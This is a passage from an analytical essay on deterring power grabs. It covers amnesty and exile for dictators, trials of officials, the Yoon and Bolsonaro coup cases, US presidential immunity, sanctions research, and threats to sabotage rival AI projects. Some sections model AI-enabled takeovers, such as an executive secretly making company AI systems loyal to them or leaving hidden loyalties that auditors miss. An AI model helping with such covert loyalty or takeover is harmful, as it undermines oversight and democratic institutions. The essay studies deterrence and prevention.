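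Debs (2010) models the same problem from the opposition's side. An outgoing dictator cannot credibly promise never to use force again, so the new rulers may decide to eliminate him, and they are more likely to do so if he has a greater capacity for violence. New rulers can have reason to worry, as in Yemen, where Ali Abdullah Saleh gave up the presidency in 2012 in return for an amnesty, stayed in the country, and later joined forces with rebels who overthrew his successor.

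Foreign governments can make a promise of safety more credible. When Yahya Jammeh of the Gambia refused to accept that he had lost an election, the United Nations, the African Union and the West African regional bloc pledged to respect his security and rights. They also promised not to punish any country that took him in (Krcmaric 2017, *Where Do Ousted Dictators Go?*). This second promise addressed the pressure on host countries that had ended Taylor's exile. Jammeh left for Equatorial Guinea in January 2017, but West African troops were already in the Gambia, so he had little chance of staying in power anyway.

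### Promises that may not last, or may invite more crimes

In 2016, El Salvador's supreme court struck down the amnesty that Snyder and Vinjamuri had praised, much as Argentina's had struck down Videla's pardon. Kim lists similar rulings in Nepal and Sierra Leone. Such rulings are welcome to victims, but they make the next offer of amnesty less valuable to the leader who receives it.

A promise that does last may encourage future offenders. Larcom and colleagues cite a remark attributed to Adolf Hitler in 1939, asking who still spoke of the destruction of the Armenians. Some historians doubt the record of that speech, but the worry does not depend on the remark.

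Larcom and colleagues also model governments that promise to prosecute a dictator but break that promise if the killing gets bad enough, because removing the dictator quickly then matters more than punishment. A dictator who wants an amnesty can therefore get one by killing more people. A firmer commitment to prosecute deters some would-be offenders, but the rest have to commit worse crimes before governments offer them amnesty.

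Their best evidence comes from Zimbabwe, where members of Robert Mugabe's government told *The New York Times* in 2009 that his lieutenants were abducting and torturing opponents to extract an amnesty. They also say Kony became more violent after the ICC charged him in 2005. That example is doubtful because Broache found that violence in northern Uganda fell after the warrants became public.

Leniency can stop short of complete impunity. Johannes Langer, a scholar of conflict resolution, told Baradhan (2026), in *Accountability Is Deferred Rather Than Delivered*, that what matters is whether an offender who avoids prison still has to tell the truth, face victims, answer to a judge and give up power. Colombia has tried leniency with and without such conditions. Under a 2016 peace deal, the FARC rebels disarmed, and a special court could give lighter sentences to those who confessed. From 2022,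 a new government suspended arrest warrants, without any of these conditions, for more than 200 members of other armed groups to keep them in negotiations. Langer says many returned to crime and the state lost track of them.

In the worked example, reducing the penalty at trial from 100 to 50 is enough to make the ruler leave. A reduced sentence can therefore end a war while still punishing the ruler, as long as the ruler believes nobody will increase the sentence later.

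### Stopping partway through an AI-enabled power grab

Someone attempting an AI-enabled power grab would probably commit serious crimes well before gaining decisive power. An executive might secretly make a company's AI systems loyal to them, or a president might defy court orders. Either could later have second thoughts, but by then colleagues may know what happened and records may prove it. They could be prosecuted if they stopped, so they would have a reason to continue until no court could try them.

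With the payoffs used above, a plotter who can stop safely should carry on only if the chance of success is above 67%. If stopping will probably lead to a full trial, and so is worth −60, the threshold falls to 27%. The threat of trial, though meant to prevent the attempt, would then give a plotter whose chance of success is between 27% and 67% a reason to complete it.

The comparison with Krcmaric's rulers is loose. They were responsible for mass killing, and many could expect death if they lost. An executive who confesses to a crime in a working democracy can expect lawyers and a fair trial, so stopping should be less frightening. Exile might also be easier to find. Krcmaric assumes that a former ruler is of little use to a host country, but someone who brings advanced AI models or knows how to build them might be valuable enough for a government to protect.

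Debs's problem may be harder to solve for people who gain power through AI than for ordinary dictators. An executive who claims to have given up control of an AI system might have kept a copy, or left a hidden loyalty in the system that auditors missed, whereas inspectors can count the tanks that a general hands over. The authorities would then have a reason to lock the executive up whatever they had promised, and the executive would know this. Better methods of inspecting AI systems would make it safer to show mercy, and so make an offer of mercy easier to believe.

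Stopping should carry some penalty, because otherwise people could start an attempt, see how it went and withdraw safely. But the penalty has to be smaller than the plotter's expected loss from carrying on, which shrinks as the attempt advances. At a 30% chance of success, the plotter in the example would still rather stop if the penalty were anything up to 55. At 60%, the penalty would have to be below 10, and above 67% even a full pardon would not persuade the plotter to stop.

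## Do trials at home deter abuses and coups?

National courts try far more officials for abuses than international courts do. Several studies have found that state violence is somewhat lower in countries that hold such trials. There is much less evidence on whether punishing coup plotters prevents coups. Recent presidents of South Korea and Brazil tried to seize or keep power even though both risked long prison sentences.

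### Trials after dictatorship and war

*Explaining the Deterrence Effect of Human Rights Prosecutions for Transitional Countries* (Kim and Sikkink, 2010) covers 100 countries that had moved towards democracy, come out of a civil war or become independent since 1974. It excludes full dictatorships, where a ruler may put officials on trial only to punish opponents.

According to the 2009 draft of their article, Kim and Sikkink scored repression in each country from 0 to 8 for every year from 1980 to 2004, combining torture, summary execution, disappearances and political imprisonment. One point is a one-step change in one of these abuses. They counted arrests and indictments as prosecutions even if nobody was convicted, because these also deprive the accused of money, freedom and prestige. By this definition, 48 of the countries had prosecuted officials. International courts acted alone in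 only 9% of the years with prosecutions, so the results mostly concern national courts.

When a country began prosecuting officials, its repression score could be expected to fall by 0.16 points at once and by about 0.32 after five years. Twenty years of prosecutions, the most any country could have, lowered it by 0.78 points in the long run. For comparison, Kim and Sikkink put the effect of moving from the harshest dictatorship to the fullest democracy at 1.12 points.

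Truth commissions, official inquiries that publish findings but punish nobody, lowered the score by 0.43 in the long run, slightly more than starting prosecutions did. Fear of prison cannot explain that effect, and Kim and Sikkink conclude that public condemnation matters as well as punishment. Dancy later made a similar argument about international sentences.

They also claim that trials deter abuses across borders. If at least four other countries in its region had held trials, a country that had held none benefited about as much as one that had. Its officials may have feared that trials would spread to their country, or come to see torture as a crime. But countries in the same region also share donors, trading partners and political trends, any of which could reduce repression in all of them at once.

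Trials in neighboring countries might also persuade a dictator to stay in power. Escriba-Folch and Wright (2011), in *Another Follow-Up to Sikkink*, expected this and tested it with Kim and Sikkink's data. A later article, *Human Rights Prosecutions and Autocratic Survival* (2015), argues that this is less likely when dictators and their closest supporters can protect their interests after a change of regime.

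### Convictions and amnesties

Kim and Sikkink recorded only whether a country held any prosecutions in a given year. Dancy, Marchesi and colleagues (2019), in *Behind Bars and Bargains*, counted individual prosecutions, guilty verdicts and amnesties after 111 transitions to democracy between 1970 and 2010. They considered only national courts and abuses by state agents under the old regime. New governments prosecuted someone after 66 of the transitions and had an amnesty after 41.

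The table shows the improvements they estimate on two scales, both running from 0 to 8.

| Policy | Freedom from state violence | Civil and political rights |
|---|---|---|
| Ten prosecutions | 0.3 points | No clear effect |
| Ten guilty verdicts | 0.6 points | No clear effect |
| One amnesty | No clear effect | 0.14 points |

These effects are small and uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of ten prosecutions runs from about 0.05 to 0.54 points, while the outbreak of a civil war lowers the same score by about 1.4. Guilty verdicts seem to have a larger effect than prosecutions in general, as one would expect if people respond to the likelihood of punishment. But prosecutions may help even without a conviction. Kim and Sikkink (2012), in *How Do Human Rights Prosecutions Improve Human Rights after Transition?*, found improvements after prosecutions that ended without one,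 and the clearest effect was on torture.

Amnesties may improve civil and political rights because a government that faces fewer threats from the army has less reason to restrict protest or ban parties. But they did not reduce state violence, and in one model each amnesty cut the apparent benefit of a prosecution by about a sixth. Dancy and colleagues also looked for the violent backlash that Snyder and Vinjamuri feared, and found no significant increase in mass killing the year after new prosecutions began.

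Neither study shows whether convicting one leader deters the next. Dancy and colleagues expect trials of high-ranking officials to have a stronger effect because leaders often plan repression, but their models do not separate these trials from trials of junior officials. Kim and Sikkink's data include trials of police officers and prison guards.

Trials may work largely by deterring the lower-level officials who would carry out abuses. Dancy and colleagues cite an argument by Tiberiu Dragu and Mattias Polborn that these officials are more likely to carry out illegal orders if they expect an amnesty. A police officer who expects a trial may refuse to torture a prisoner even if the minister who wants it done feels safe from prosecution. For the minister, this is closer to deterrence by denial than by punishment.

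### Were these countries already improving?

A country that can put its own police on trial probably has fairly independent courts and an army that obeys civilians. Those conditions could reduce torture whether or not anyone stands trial, which would make the trials look more useful than they are.

Both studies control for democracy, civil war and wealth, and compare countries with themselves over time. Dancy and colleagues also matched transitions that were similar in earlier abuses, judicial independence and how the dictatorship ended. Two of their findings count against the objection. Prosecutions were more common where repression had been worse, which would tend to hide any benefit. Other things being equal, state violence also got slightly worse over the years after a transition, so a general trend of improvement cannot explain the results.

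The remaining difficulty is that a government may decide to reform its police and prosecute the worst offenders at the same time, so the reforms could account for the apparent effect of the prosecutions. Dancy and colleagues calculate that unmeasured differences of this kind would have to matter several times as much as the measured ones to explain away the effect. They think this unlikely, but their calculation assumes that the measured factors are a fair guide to the unmeasured ones.

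Kim and Sikkink tried to solve the problem by first predicting which countries would hold trials, using factors that included trials elsewhere in the region. This method works only if those factors affect repression solely by making trials more likely. Yet they also claim that trials in neighbouring countries reduce repression directly, which conflicts with that condition.

Trials of officials therefore probably reduce abuses a little in new democracies. The evidence that they rarely make matters worse is stronger than the evidence for any particular size of benefit.

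### Does punishing plotters prevent coups?

Ku and Nzelibe's African data show that failed coup plotters usually fare badly, but there is little evidence on whether their fate discourages others. The studies of trials measure torture and killing, not coups. Comparisons between countries are misleading because frequent coups can lead to harsher penalties.

Individual cases give mixed evidence. Greece tried the colonels who had ruled it until 1974, and Dancy and colleagues credit the guilty verdicts with helping to end the army's interference in politics. But the colonels had brought the country close to war with Turkey over Cyprus, which discredited them before any trial. In 2014 a Turkish court sentenced Kenan Evren, who led the country's 1980 coup, to life in prison, but soldiers attempted another coup two years later.

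Prosecutions can also provoke soldiers to rebel. In 1987, Argentine officers revolted against trials for abuses under military rule, and Congress passed a law protecting lower-ranking officers from prosecution.

Leniency has mixed results too. Hugo Chávez led a failed coup in Venezuela in 1992, left prison after a pardon in 1994 and was elected president four years later. In Ghana, Jerry Rawlings was on trial for a failed mutiny in 1979 when other soldiers freed him and put him in power. He handed power to an elected government that year, then overthrew it in a coup in 1981. If his trial had been completed, it might have prevented the 1981 coup by keeping him in prison, even if it deterred no one else. Criminologists call this incapacitation, and a fall in coups after a round of trials could reflect either incapacitation or deterrence.

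### Martial law in South Korea

Yoon Suk Yeol, then president of South Korea, declared martial law late on 3 December 2024 and sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly, which the opposition controlled. Lawmakers broke through the blockade and voted to end martial law, which lasted about six hours.

Some commanders had held back. Kwak Jong-keun, the head of the army's special forces, said days later that he had received an order to drag lawmakers out of the building but had kept his troops from doing so, because the order was plainly illegal and the troops could be held legally responsible. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, from the command that defends Seoul, testified that he told reinforcements to wait at a bridge instead of going on to parliament. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office in April 2025, attributed the speed of the vote to resistance by citizens and the passive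 conduct of soldiers and police.

Kwak's account is unusually direct evidence that fear of prosecution can weaken an attempt to seize power. But he had sent the troops to parliament, so he had good reason to portray his motives favorably.

Presidential guards stopped investigators from arresting Yoon at their first attempt. On the second, in January 2025, most of the guards stood aside. He has since faced several trials:

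- **Insurrection.** A court sentenced him to life imprisonment in February 2026, ruling that he had sent troops to paralyse parliament and arrest politicians. Prosecutors have asked for the death penalty on appeal, according to The Korea Times' *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial law* (2026). The ruling is due on 26 January 2027, as EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026) reports.
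- **Obstruction.** In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence for bypassing cabinet members, falsifying the martial law proclamation and using guards to resist arrest. This was the first of his cases to reach that court, Kim Tong-hyung (2026), in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, reports.
- **Drone flights.** On 4 December 2026 an appeals court reduced his sentence from 30 years to 23 for sending drones into North Korea to provoke a response that would justify martial law. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) adds that his former defence minister also received 23 years, and the former head of military counterintelligence ten.
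- **Perjury.** In November 2026 the Supreme Court confirmed his acquittal, The Korea Times' *Supreme Court confirms ex-President Yoon's acquittal in perjury case* (2026) reports.

Yoon had good reason to know the risk, since he had been the country's chief prosecutor. Under South Korean law, the leader of an insurrection can receive only death or life imprisonment (Xinhua, *S. Korea's special counsel seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon*, 2026). In 1996, courts convicted two former presidents, Chun Doo-hwan and Roh Tae-woo, over a coup in 1979 and the killing of protesters in 1980. Both were pardoned and released at the end of 1997, about two years after their arrest.

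A harsher law could hardly have deterred Yoon. He may have expected to succeed, or to be pardoned as Chun was. He maintains that he only wanted to warn the opposition, and if so, he may not have thought he was committing a crime. But he does not seem to have acted on impulse. The drone flights took place around October 2024, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026), and the appeals court found that he had approved them to create the conditions for martial law.

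### The coup plot in Brazil

Jair Bolsonaro, then president of Brazil, lost the October 2022 election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. Prosecutors alleged that he then plotted to stay in power and that the plot included plans to kill Lula. The commanders of the army and the air force testified that Bolsonaro had discussed emergency measures with them and that they had refused to take part. The army commander, Marco Antônio Freire Gomes, said he had also warned Bolsonaro of possible legal consequences. The air force commander said the navy commander had offered his troops. The Supreme Court later convicted the navy commander.

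Lula took office on schedule. On 8 January 2023, a week later, Bolsonaro's supporters ransacked government buildings in Brasília and called for Lula's removal.

Brazil's Supreme Court sentenced Bolsonaro to 27 years in September 2025. He is the first former Brazilian president convicted of attempting a coup, according to ABC News' *Brazil Supreme Court reviews law that would reduce ex-president Bolsonaro's sentence* (2026). He was also convicted on four other counts, including membership of an armed criminal organisation and attempting to abolish the democratic rule of law by violence. Now 71, he is serving the sentence at home because of poor health.

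Bolsonaro may not serve his full sentence. In 2026 Congress passed a law that makes sentences for these crimes more lenient, which could also help more than 450 people jailed over the riots. The Supreme Court suspended the law while it considered whether the law was constitutional. The Straits Times' *Majority of Brazil's top court backs law* (2026) reports that by 6 December six of the court's ten justices had voted to uphold it, including Alexandre de Moraes, who oversaw Bolsonaro's case. Voting is open until 15 December, and a request for further review would postpone the decision until March. Mann's *Brazil Court Weighs Bolsonaro Sentence Law* (2026) notes that upholding the law would not automatically shorten any sentence. Moraes is expected to rule on any new calculation.

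Bolsonaro had less reason than Yoon to expect prison. Brazil's military rulers passed an amnesty in 1979 that protected them after they gave up power, and Dancy and colleagues use Brazil as an example of how failing to convict may signal a low risk of punishment. But South Korea had convicted its coup leaders, and Yoon acted anyway. Two cases cannot show how much a country's record matters. Selection also biases them, since a president deterred by the threat of punishment would never have come to public attention.

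The threat of punishment did not stop either president, though it may have influenced the officers they needed. Both went on trial only because they failed. If Yoon's troops had arrested the opposition's leaders, probably no one would have prosecuted him.

The new Brazilian law shows why a plotter with a large following might discount even a long sentence. Bolsonaro's allies had enough votes in Congress to change the law, and his son Flávio reached the second round of the October 2026 presidential election before losing to Lula. If Flávio had won, he could have issued a pardon for his father, though the Supreme Court might have struck it down, as it did in 2023 with a pardon that Jair Bolsonaro had granted to an ally.

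### What protects a ruler in office

Many constitutions protect a sitting president from prosecution. South Korea's makes an exception for insurrection and treason, which allowed investigators to arrest Yoon before his removal from office. The protection still covers other crimes, and courts postponed the criminal trials of Yoon's successor, Lee Jae Myung, after he won the presidency in 2025. In Brazil, two-thirds of the lower house must agree before a sitting president can stand trial, and in 2017 deputies twice blocked charges against President Michel Temer.

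Immunity for sitting presidents prevents a hostile prosecutor from paralysing an elected government. But if the immunity ends with the term of office, a president who has committed crimes has one more reason not to leave.

A president without formal immunity can still be protected by controlling the prosecutors who would have to bring the case. The prosecutor-general who charged Bolsonaro was Lula's nominee, and Bolsonaro had little reason to expect that his own nominee would have charged him. South Korea used an independent counsel for the main cases against Yoon, but parliament created that office only after he had lost power.

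Pardons can remove a penalty after conviction or, in some countries, before any charge. In the earlier worked example, an attempt to seize power was worthwhile if its chance of success was above 71%. If immunity, pardons and a friendly prosecutor cut the chance of punishment after failure from 80% to 20%, that threshold would fall to 38%.

### Presidential immunity in the United States

Donald Trump faced federal charges over his efforts to overturn the 2020 election. In *Trump v. United States*, decided on 1 July 2024, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that former presidents have broad immunity for what they did in office:

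- They have absolute immunity when they use core powers that the Constitution gives to the president alone, such as the power to pardon.
- They have at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. Prosecutors can overcome it only by showing that a prosecution would pose no danger of intruding on the authority and functions of the executive branch.
- They have no immunity for unofficial acts.

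Judges cannot consider a president's motives when deciding whether an act was official. The Supreme Court also gave Trump absolute immunity for his discussions with Justice Department officials about investigations. A president who tells the department to drop a case against an ally is therefore unlikely to face prosecution for it, even after leaving office.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that a president who ordered Navy commandos to assassinate a rival, or organised a military coup to stay in power, would now be immune from prosecution. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, accused the dissenters of "fear mongering" but did not explain how a court should decide such a case.

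Legal scholars disagree about how far the ruling protects a president's orders to the armed forces. Some read it as giving absolute immunity for any such order, because the Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief. If judges cannot ask why a president sent troops to a city, they may be unable to tell an emergency from a pretext. Others reply that the president shares power over the military with Congress, which declares war and makes the rules that govern the armed forces, so immunity would be presumptive at most. Some also argue that an order to murder someone or cancel an election could not be an official act, because no president has the authority to give it.

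No court has settled the question. Prosecutors dropped the election case against Trump after he won in 2024, because the Justice Department does not prosecute sitting presidents.

The ruling does not protect the people who carry out a president's orders. American soldiers have a duty to disobey clearly illegal orders, and those who follow them can face a court martial. But the president can pardon federal crimes, including offences under military law, and could promise pardons in advance. On returning to office in January 2025, Trump granted clemency to about 1,500 people charged over the attack on the Capitol four years earlier. An officer who expected a pardon would feel less of the fear that Kwak described in Seoul. A state could still prosecute that officer, because a presidential pardon does not cover state crimes, although federal personnel can sometimes claim immunity from state charges.

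## Do sanctions and threats from other states restrain leaders?

A president who is immune from prosecution at home, or who controls the prosecutors, may still face penalties from abroad. Other governments can block trade, freeze bank accounts, cut off aid and refuse visas without arresting anyone. These are among the few penalties that can reach someone who has already seized power, though having a foreign bank account frozen is much milder than going to prison.

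### Three aims of sanctions

United Nations University's *UN Targeted Sanctions* (2017) distinguishes three purposes of sanctions: to coerce a target into changing its conduct, to constrain what it can do, and to signal that it has violated an international norm. A signal may also deter other leaders considering the same conduct. Biersteker and van Bergeijk's *How and When Do Sanctions Work?* points out that one measure can serve several purposes. For example, freezing a terrorist financier's assets may persuade that person to stop, and even if it doesn't, it leaves the terrorist group with less money.

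Coercion resembles deterrence by punishment, since the target suffers until it complies, while constraint is closer to deterrence by denial. Britain's blockade of Germany in the First World War was meant to both coerce and constrain. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) concludes that the blockade helped to defeat Germany militarily but failed as coercion, because the German government did not surrender until its military position was hopeless.

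The effects of sanctions on other leaders and on the target's future plans are the hardest to judge. Hufbauer's *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed* rated the 2014 sanctions on Russia a marginal failure because Russia kept Crimea and went on supporting separatists in eastern Ukraine. Hufbauer saw one possible benefit, that Vladimir Putin had not extended his ambitions to the whole of Ukraine. Russia launched a full-scale invasion in 2022, so the sanctions at most delayed a wider war.

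### How often do sanctions work?

Most published success rates for sanctions measure coercion. The best known comes from Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, who studied 115 cases from 1914 to 1990 and counted 40 successes. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the country imposing sanctions got what it wanted and on how much the sanctions contributed. A case was a success if it scored at least 3 on both scales. A 3 meant a "somewhat successful" result on the first scale and a "modest" contribution from sanctions on the second.

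Pape re-examined the 40 successes using a stricter test. The target had to concede a significant part of the demands after sanctions were threatened or imposed, and no other explanation could be more credible. Only five cases passed. Pape attributes 18 of the others to force. India, for example, conquered the state of Hyderabad in four days in 1948. Rhodesia's white minority government gave up power in 1979, after 14 years of sanctions, but Pape credits guerrillas who had gained bases in Mozambique and more Soviet and Chinese aid. Of the remaining 17 cases, eight produced no meaningful concession, six did not involve economic sanctions as Pape defines them, and three were unclear.

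This test gives sanctions no credit when they help military force succeed. That suits Pape's question of whether sanctions alone can achieve political goals, but it may understate what they add to other kinds of pressure. Some of Pape's judgements are also debatable. For example, he attributes the British and French retreat from Suez in 1956 to a Soviet nuclear threat, but many historians give more weight to American financial pressure on Britain.

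*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, by Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), covers a much larger set of cases, including threats that were never carried out. Almost half are purely trade disputes, which Pape excludes because a government arguing over tariffs is only trying to maximise its wealth. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of researchers, studied United Nations sanctions directed at particular people, companies or sectors. *UN targeted sanctions datasets (1991–2013)*, by Biersteker, Eckert and colleagues (2018), describes the Consortium's data, and Biersteker and van Bergeijk report the success rates.

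| Source | Cases | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott | 115, from 1914 to 1990 | A partly successful result, with at least a modest contribution from sanctions | About a third |
| Pape | The same 115 | A significant concession that nothing else explains better | 4% |
| Morgan and colleagues | 1,412 threatened or imposed, from 1945 to 2005 | The target gives in, fully or partly | 27% |
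| Morgan and colleagues | The 1,024 with a known outcome | The target gives in or negotiates a settlement | 56% |
| Biersteker and van Bergeijk | UN targeted sanctions | The target changes its conduct | 10% |
| Biersteker and van Bergeijk | UN targeted sanctions | The sanctions constrain the target or send it a signal | 27% |

Morgan and colleagues' success rate rises from 27% to 56% if one counts negotiated settlements as successes and excludes cases with no known outcome. Both figures are correct, but a settlement may include concessions by the country that made the threat, so 56% is a poor estimate of how often leaders back down.

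In Hufbauer's later count, which runs to 2014, sanctions still succeeded in about a third of 224 episodes. The success rate was 47% against democracies and 27% against autocracies. It was 46% when the two sides had been on good terms and 18% when they had been hostile. Sanctions meant to stop smaller military ventures failed in all ten cases since 1970. Sanctions are therefore more likely to work against a president who is dismantling a democracy that has many friendly trading partners than against an established dictator, provided those partners act early.

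Sanctions seem to work more often when states impose them together. Morgan and colleagues found that, by the stricter definition, sanctions by several states succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 31% for sanctions by one state. Hufbauer's figures since 1970 imply a success rate of about 44% when the United States acted with others and 20% when it acted alone, though Hufbauer warns that large coalitions often weaken their sanctions to reach agreement. Part of this gap may arise because states find it easier to unite against weaker or more isolated targets.

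### Why successful threats are hard to count

A government that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has good reason to concede as soon as it believes the threat. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, therefore argues that most of the successes of economic coercion should come before anyone imposes sanctions. The governments that do face sanctions are mostly those that have decided they can endure them. Nooruddin (2011) criticises earlier research for using data only on cases in which sanctions were imposed, which creates this selection effect.

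Suppose 100 governments are threatened with sanctions. Fifty give in at once, and 10 of the other 50 give in after sanctions begin. A study of only the imposed sanctions would report a 20% success rate, although threats and sanctions together worked in 60% of cases.

Morgan and colleagues' data partly support Drezner's argument, which predicts that a clear majority of successes come at the threat stage. Of the 576 successes by their broader definition, 262 (45%) came at that stage. Threats can also backfire. Wood (2008), in *A Hand upon the Throat of the Nation*, cites research suggesting that American threats against China after the Tiananmen Square massacre did not improve human rights and may have made them worse.

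Even data on threats leave out leaders who behaved well because they expected sanctions if they didn't. American law, for instance, threatens sanctions against any country that sponsors terrorism. Morgan and colleagues count such a law as a threat only against countries that break it, because otherwise every country that didn't sponsor terrorism would count as a success for the law. This is sensible, but it means their data cannot show how many leaders a permanent rule against coups has deterred.

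### What sanctions do to rulers

Sanctions may weaken a ruler's hold on office even if they fail to change policy. Marinov (*Do Economic Sanctions Destabilize Country Leaders?*, 2005) found that sanctions destabilise the leaders they target, and argues that they cannot coerce a leader without doing so. A more recent study, summarised in E-International Relations, looked only at sanctions that explicitly aim to promote democracy. It found that, on average, the targeted countries were more democratic and their authoritarian leaders were more likely to lose power. Some of this could be a selection effect, because governments may prefer to sanction rulers who already look weak.

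A ruler in danger of losing power may turn to violence. Wood argues that sanctions leave less money for the ruler's supporters, who become more likely to defect, and may also encourage protest, so the ruler uses repression to prevent both. To test this, Wood used data from 1976 to 2001 to compare the severity of American and UN sanctions with government abuses, such as killing and torture, a year later.

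Repression was worse after sanctions, especially the harshest ones. UN trade sanctions seemed to have a larger effect than American ones, probably because the target had fewer other countries to trade with. UN arms embargoes had no clear effect. In democracies, though, UN sanctions were followed by less repression. Wood controlled for civil war, protest and earlier repression, but acknowledges that governments often face sanctions when they are already becoming less stable and more violent, which makes it hard to tell how much of the repression the sanctions caused.

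Marinov's and Wood's findings are compatible, since sanctions may lead rulers to use violence by endangering their position. This is worrying because a ruler who survives sanctions by killing protesters has one more reason to fear trial and cling to power.

The danger to a ruler also depends on who bears the losses from sanctions. In the 1990s, Iraq's government could shift them onto its opponents and reward its supporters. Biersteker and van Bergeijk note that personal dictatorships and monarchies are more vulnerable to sanctions than military governments and single-party states, because they have tended to rely more on money from abroad. Rulers who fear for their lives if they comply, or who are committed to an ideology, are much harder to coerce.

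### Asset freezes and travel bans

Targeted sanctions are supposed to avoid some of these problems by hurting decision-makers instead of the whole population. By Morgan and colleagues' classification, 60% of sanctions were already targeted between 1945 and 1950, meaning that they were aimed at a country's leaders, businesses or armed forces. The share reached 80% in the 1990s and then fell to 51%.

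Some sanctions are narrower, freezing the assets of named individuals or banning them from travelling. The UN used these in Angola and Liberia in the 1990s and early 2000s against people it considered responsible for war crimes or a threat to peace. Biersteker and van Bergeijk think they suit such cases because people fighting for survival are unlikely to give in but may still need money and supplies. Some people the UN listed for financing terrorism felt no shame because they believed in their cause, but their neighbours shunned them. The UN success rates of 10% and 27% cover many kinds of measures, so they do not measure the effect of a travel ban or an asset freeze alone.

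An asset freeze affects only property that other governments can reach. It could worry a minister with a house in London, or the head of an AI company with investors and customers abroad, while they are still deciding whether to join a plot. It matters less to a ruler who has gained control of a rich state's treasury. The person affected also needs to know how to get the sanctions lifted, because a leader who expects the freeze to continue whatever they do has no reason to change course. Sabatini and Isard (2025) recommend that governments announce a limited goal from the beginning and explain it to the target.

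### Penalties for coups

The threat of international penalties has helped stop at least one attempt to take power. In April 1996 General Lino Oviedo, the head of Paraguay's army, refused an order to step down and demanded the president's resignation. Paraguay's partners in Mercosur, a South American trade bloc, and the United States warned that they would isolate the country, and Oviedo backed down. Hufbauer lists this as a coup that the mere threat of sanctions reversed. But Oviedo also faced public protests, and parts of the armed forces had stayed loyal to the president. Two years later, Mercosur adopted a rule that lets it suspend a member if democracy breaks down there.

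The African Union suspends governments that take power unconstitutionally, and its rules bar coup leaders from standing in the elections meant to restore civilian rule. Even so, soldiers carried out eight successful coups between August 2020 and August 2023: two each in Mali and Burkina Faso, and one each in Guinea, Sudan, Niger and Gabon. The African Union suspended all six countries.

The African Union has penalized coups inconsistently. It did not suspend Chad in 2021, when a military council took over after the president's death. In Gabon, the coup leader won a presidential election in April 2025, and the African Union then readmitted the country despite its rule against coup leaders running for election.

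The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) went further than suspension but could not sustain the pressure. It imposed severe sanctions on Mali in January 2022 and lifted them that July, after the military government promised elections by 2024, which it later postponed. After the coup in Niger in July 2023, ECOWAS closed borders, froze assets and threatened to use force to restore the elected president. It never invaded, and it lifted most of the sanctions in February 2024 while the president was still a prisoner. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left ECOWAS in January 2025.

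The rules may still have deterred some plotters, but anyone planning a coup in 2023 could see that most of those who had seized power since 2020 still held it. Biersteker and van Bergeijk warn that a threat nobody carries out makes later threats less credible. They also think that sanctions by a regional organisation are more legitimate when the target is a member. But a member government that dislikes the rules can leave, as the departures from ECOWAS show.

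### Threatening to sabotage an AI project

Sanctions imposed after a takeover would come too late if the winner already held decisive power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states can deter a rival's bid for dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage it before it succeeds. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which an attack by either side would destroy both.

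A government has less to gain from a race for dominance through superintelligence if it expects rivals to sabotage its project, so it may not start one. Rivals have a reason to stop the project whether or not the government can control the system, because losing control would endanger every country and keeping control might let it dominate the others. They could begin with spying and covert interference, then move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think states are already in roughly this position.

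A rival state's threat to stop an AI project deters mainly by denial, because the project would fail before it gave anyone decisive power. Few people would accept that a rival state has the right to judge the project, so the threat is not a form of accountability.

Whether the threat is credible depends partly on what rivals can see. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that satellites can spot large data centres and that spies can probably learn what happens inside most AI companies. They also expect that states would accept inspections to avoid being attacked by mistake. AI systems might carry out these inspections and report only whether a site was following the agreed limits, which would protect its commercial secrets. The argument is more convincing for a huge new building than for a change in software, because a data centre may look the same from above whether it is answering customers' questions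 or running automated AI research.

Rivals may also struggle to decide when to act. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that automated research could compress a decade of AI progress into a year. A rival that waited for clear evidence might act too late, but acting on early suspicions might mean attacking an ordinary commercial project. They argue, however, that a project would be exposed for a long time, starting with the construction of its data centres. Building everything underground could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the project might still be vulnerable to hackers or disloyal employees. They would also like states to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. But the claim that a project would be exposed for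 a long time assumes that it needs new facilities. If better software made existing facilities sufficient, rivals could have much less warning.

Sabotage could also start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states make clear in advance which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and develop cyberattacks so they don't have to use missiles. These steps would reduce the danger, but they conflict with another part of the proposal. Deterrence requires each side to know that the other is willing and able to sabotage its projects, but covert sabotage is appealing partly because the victim may mistake it for a technical fault. A government that makes this mistake does not learn from the attack that its rival is willing and able to sabotage it.

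Governments may also hesitate when it is time to act. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not do so, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. American leaders evidently preferred living with a new nuclear power to risking an attack. They might choose differently if they expected a rival to gain complete dominance, but they would have to be confident of that before it happened.

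The proposal offers less protection against a president or executive who wants to control only their own country. Foreign governments might not notice a secret loyalty in that country's AI systems, and might not risk war over it if they did. Fear of foreign sabotage could also make such a takeover easier, because it would give a government a good reason to restrict its most advanced AI to a few trusted people, which is the exclusive access Forethought warns about.

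### States that no longer need their trading partners

How well economic pressure works depends on how much the target would lose. Biersteker and van Bergeijk report that sanctions succeed almost half the time when trade between the two sides is worth more than 10% of the target's GDP, compared with a third of the time overall. When there is little trade, failures far outnumber successes.

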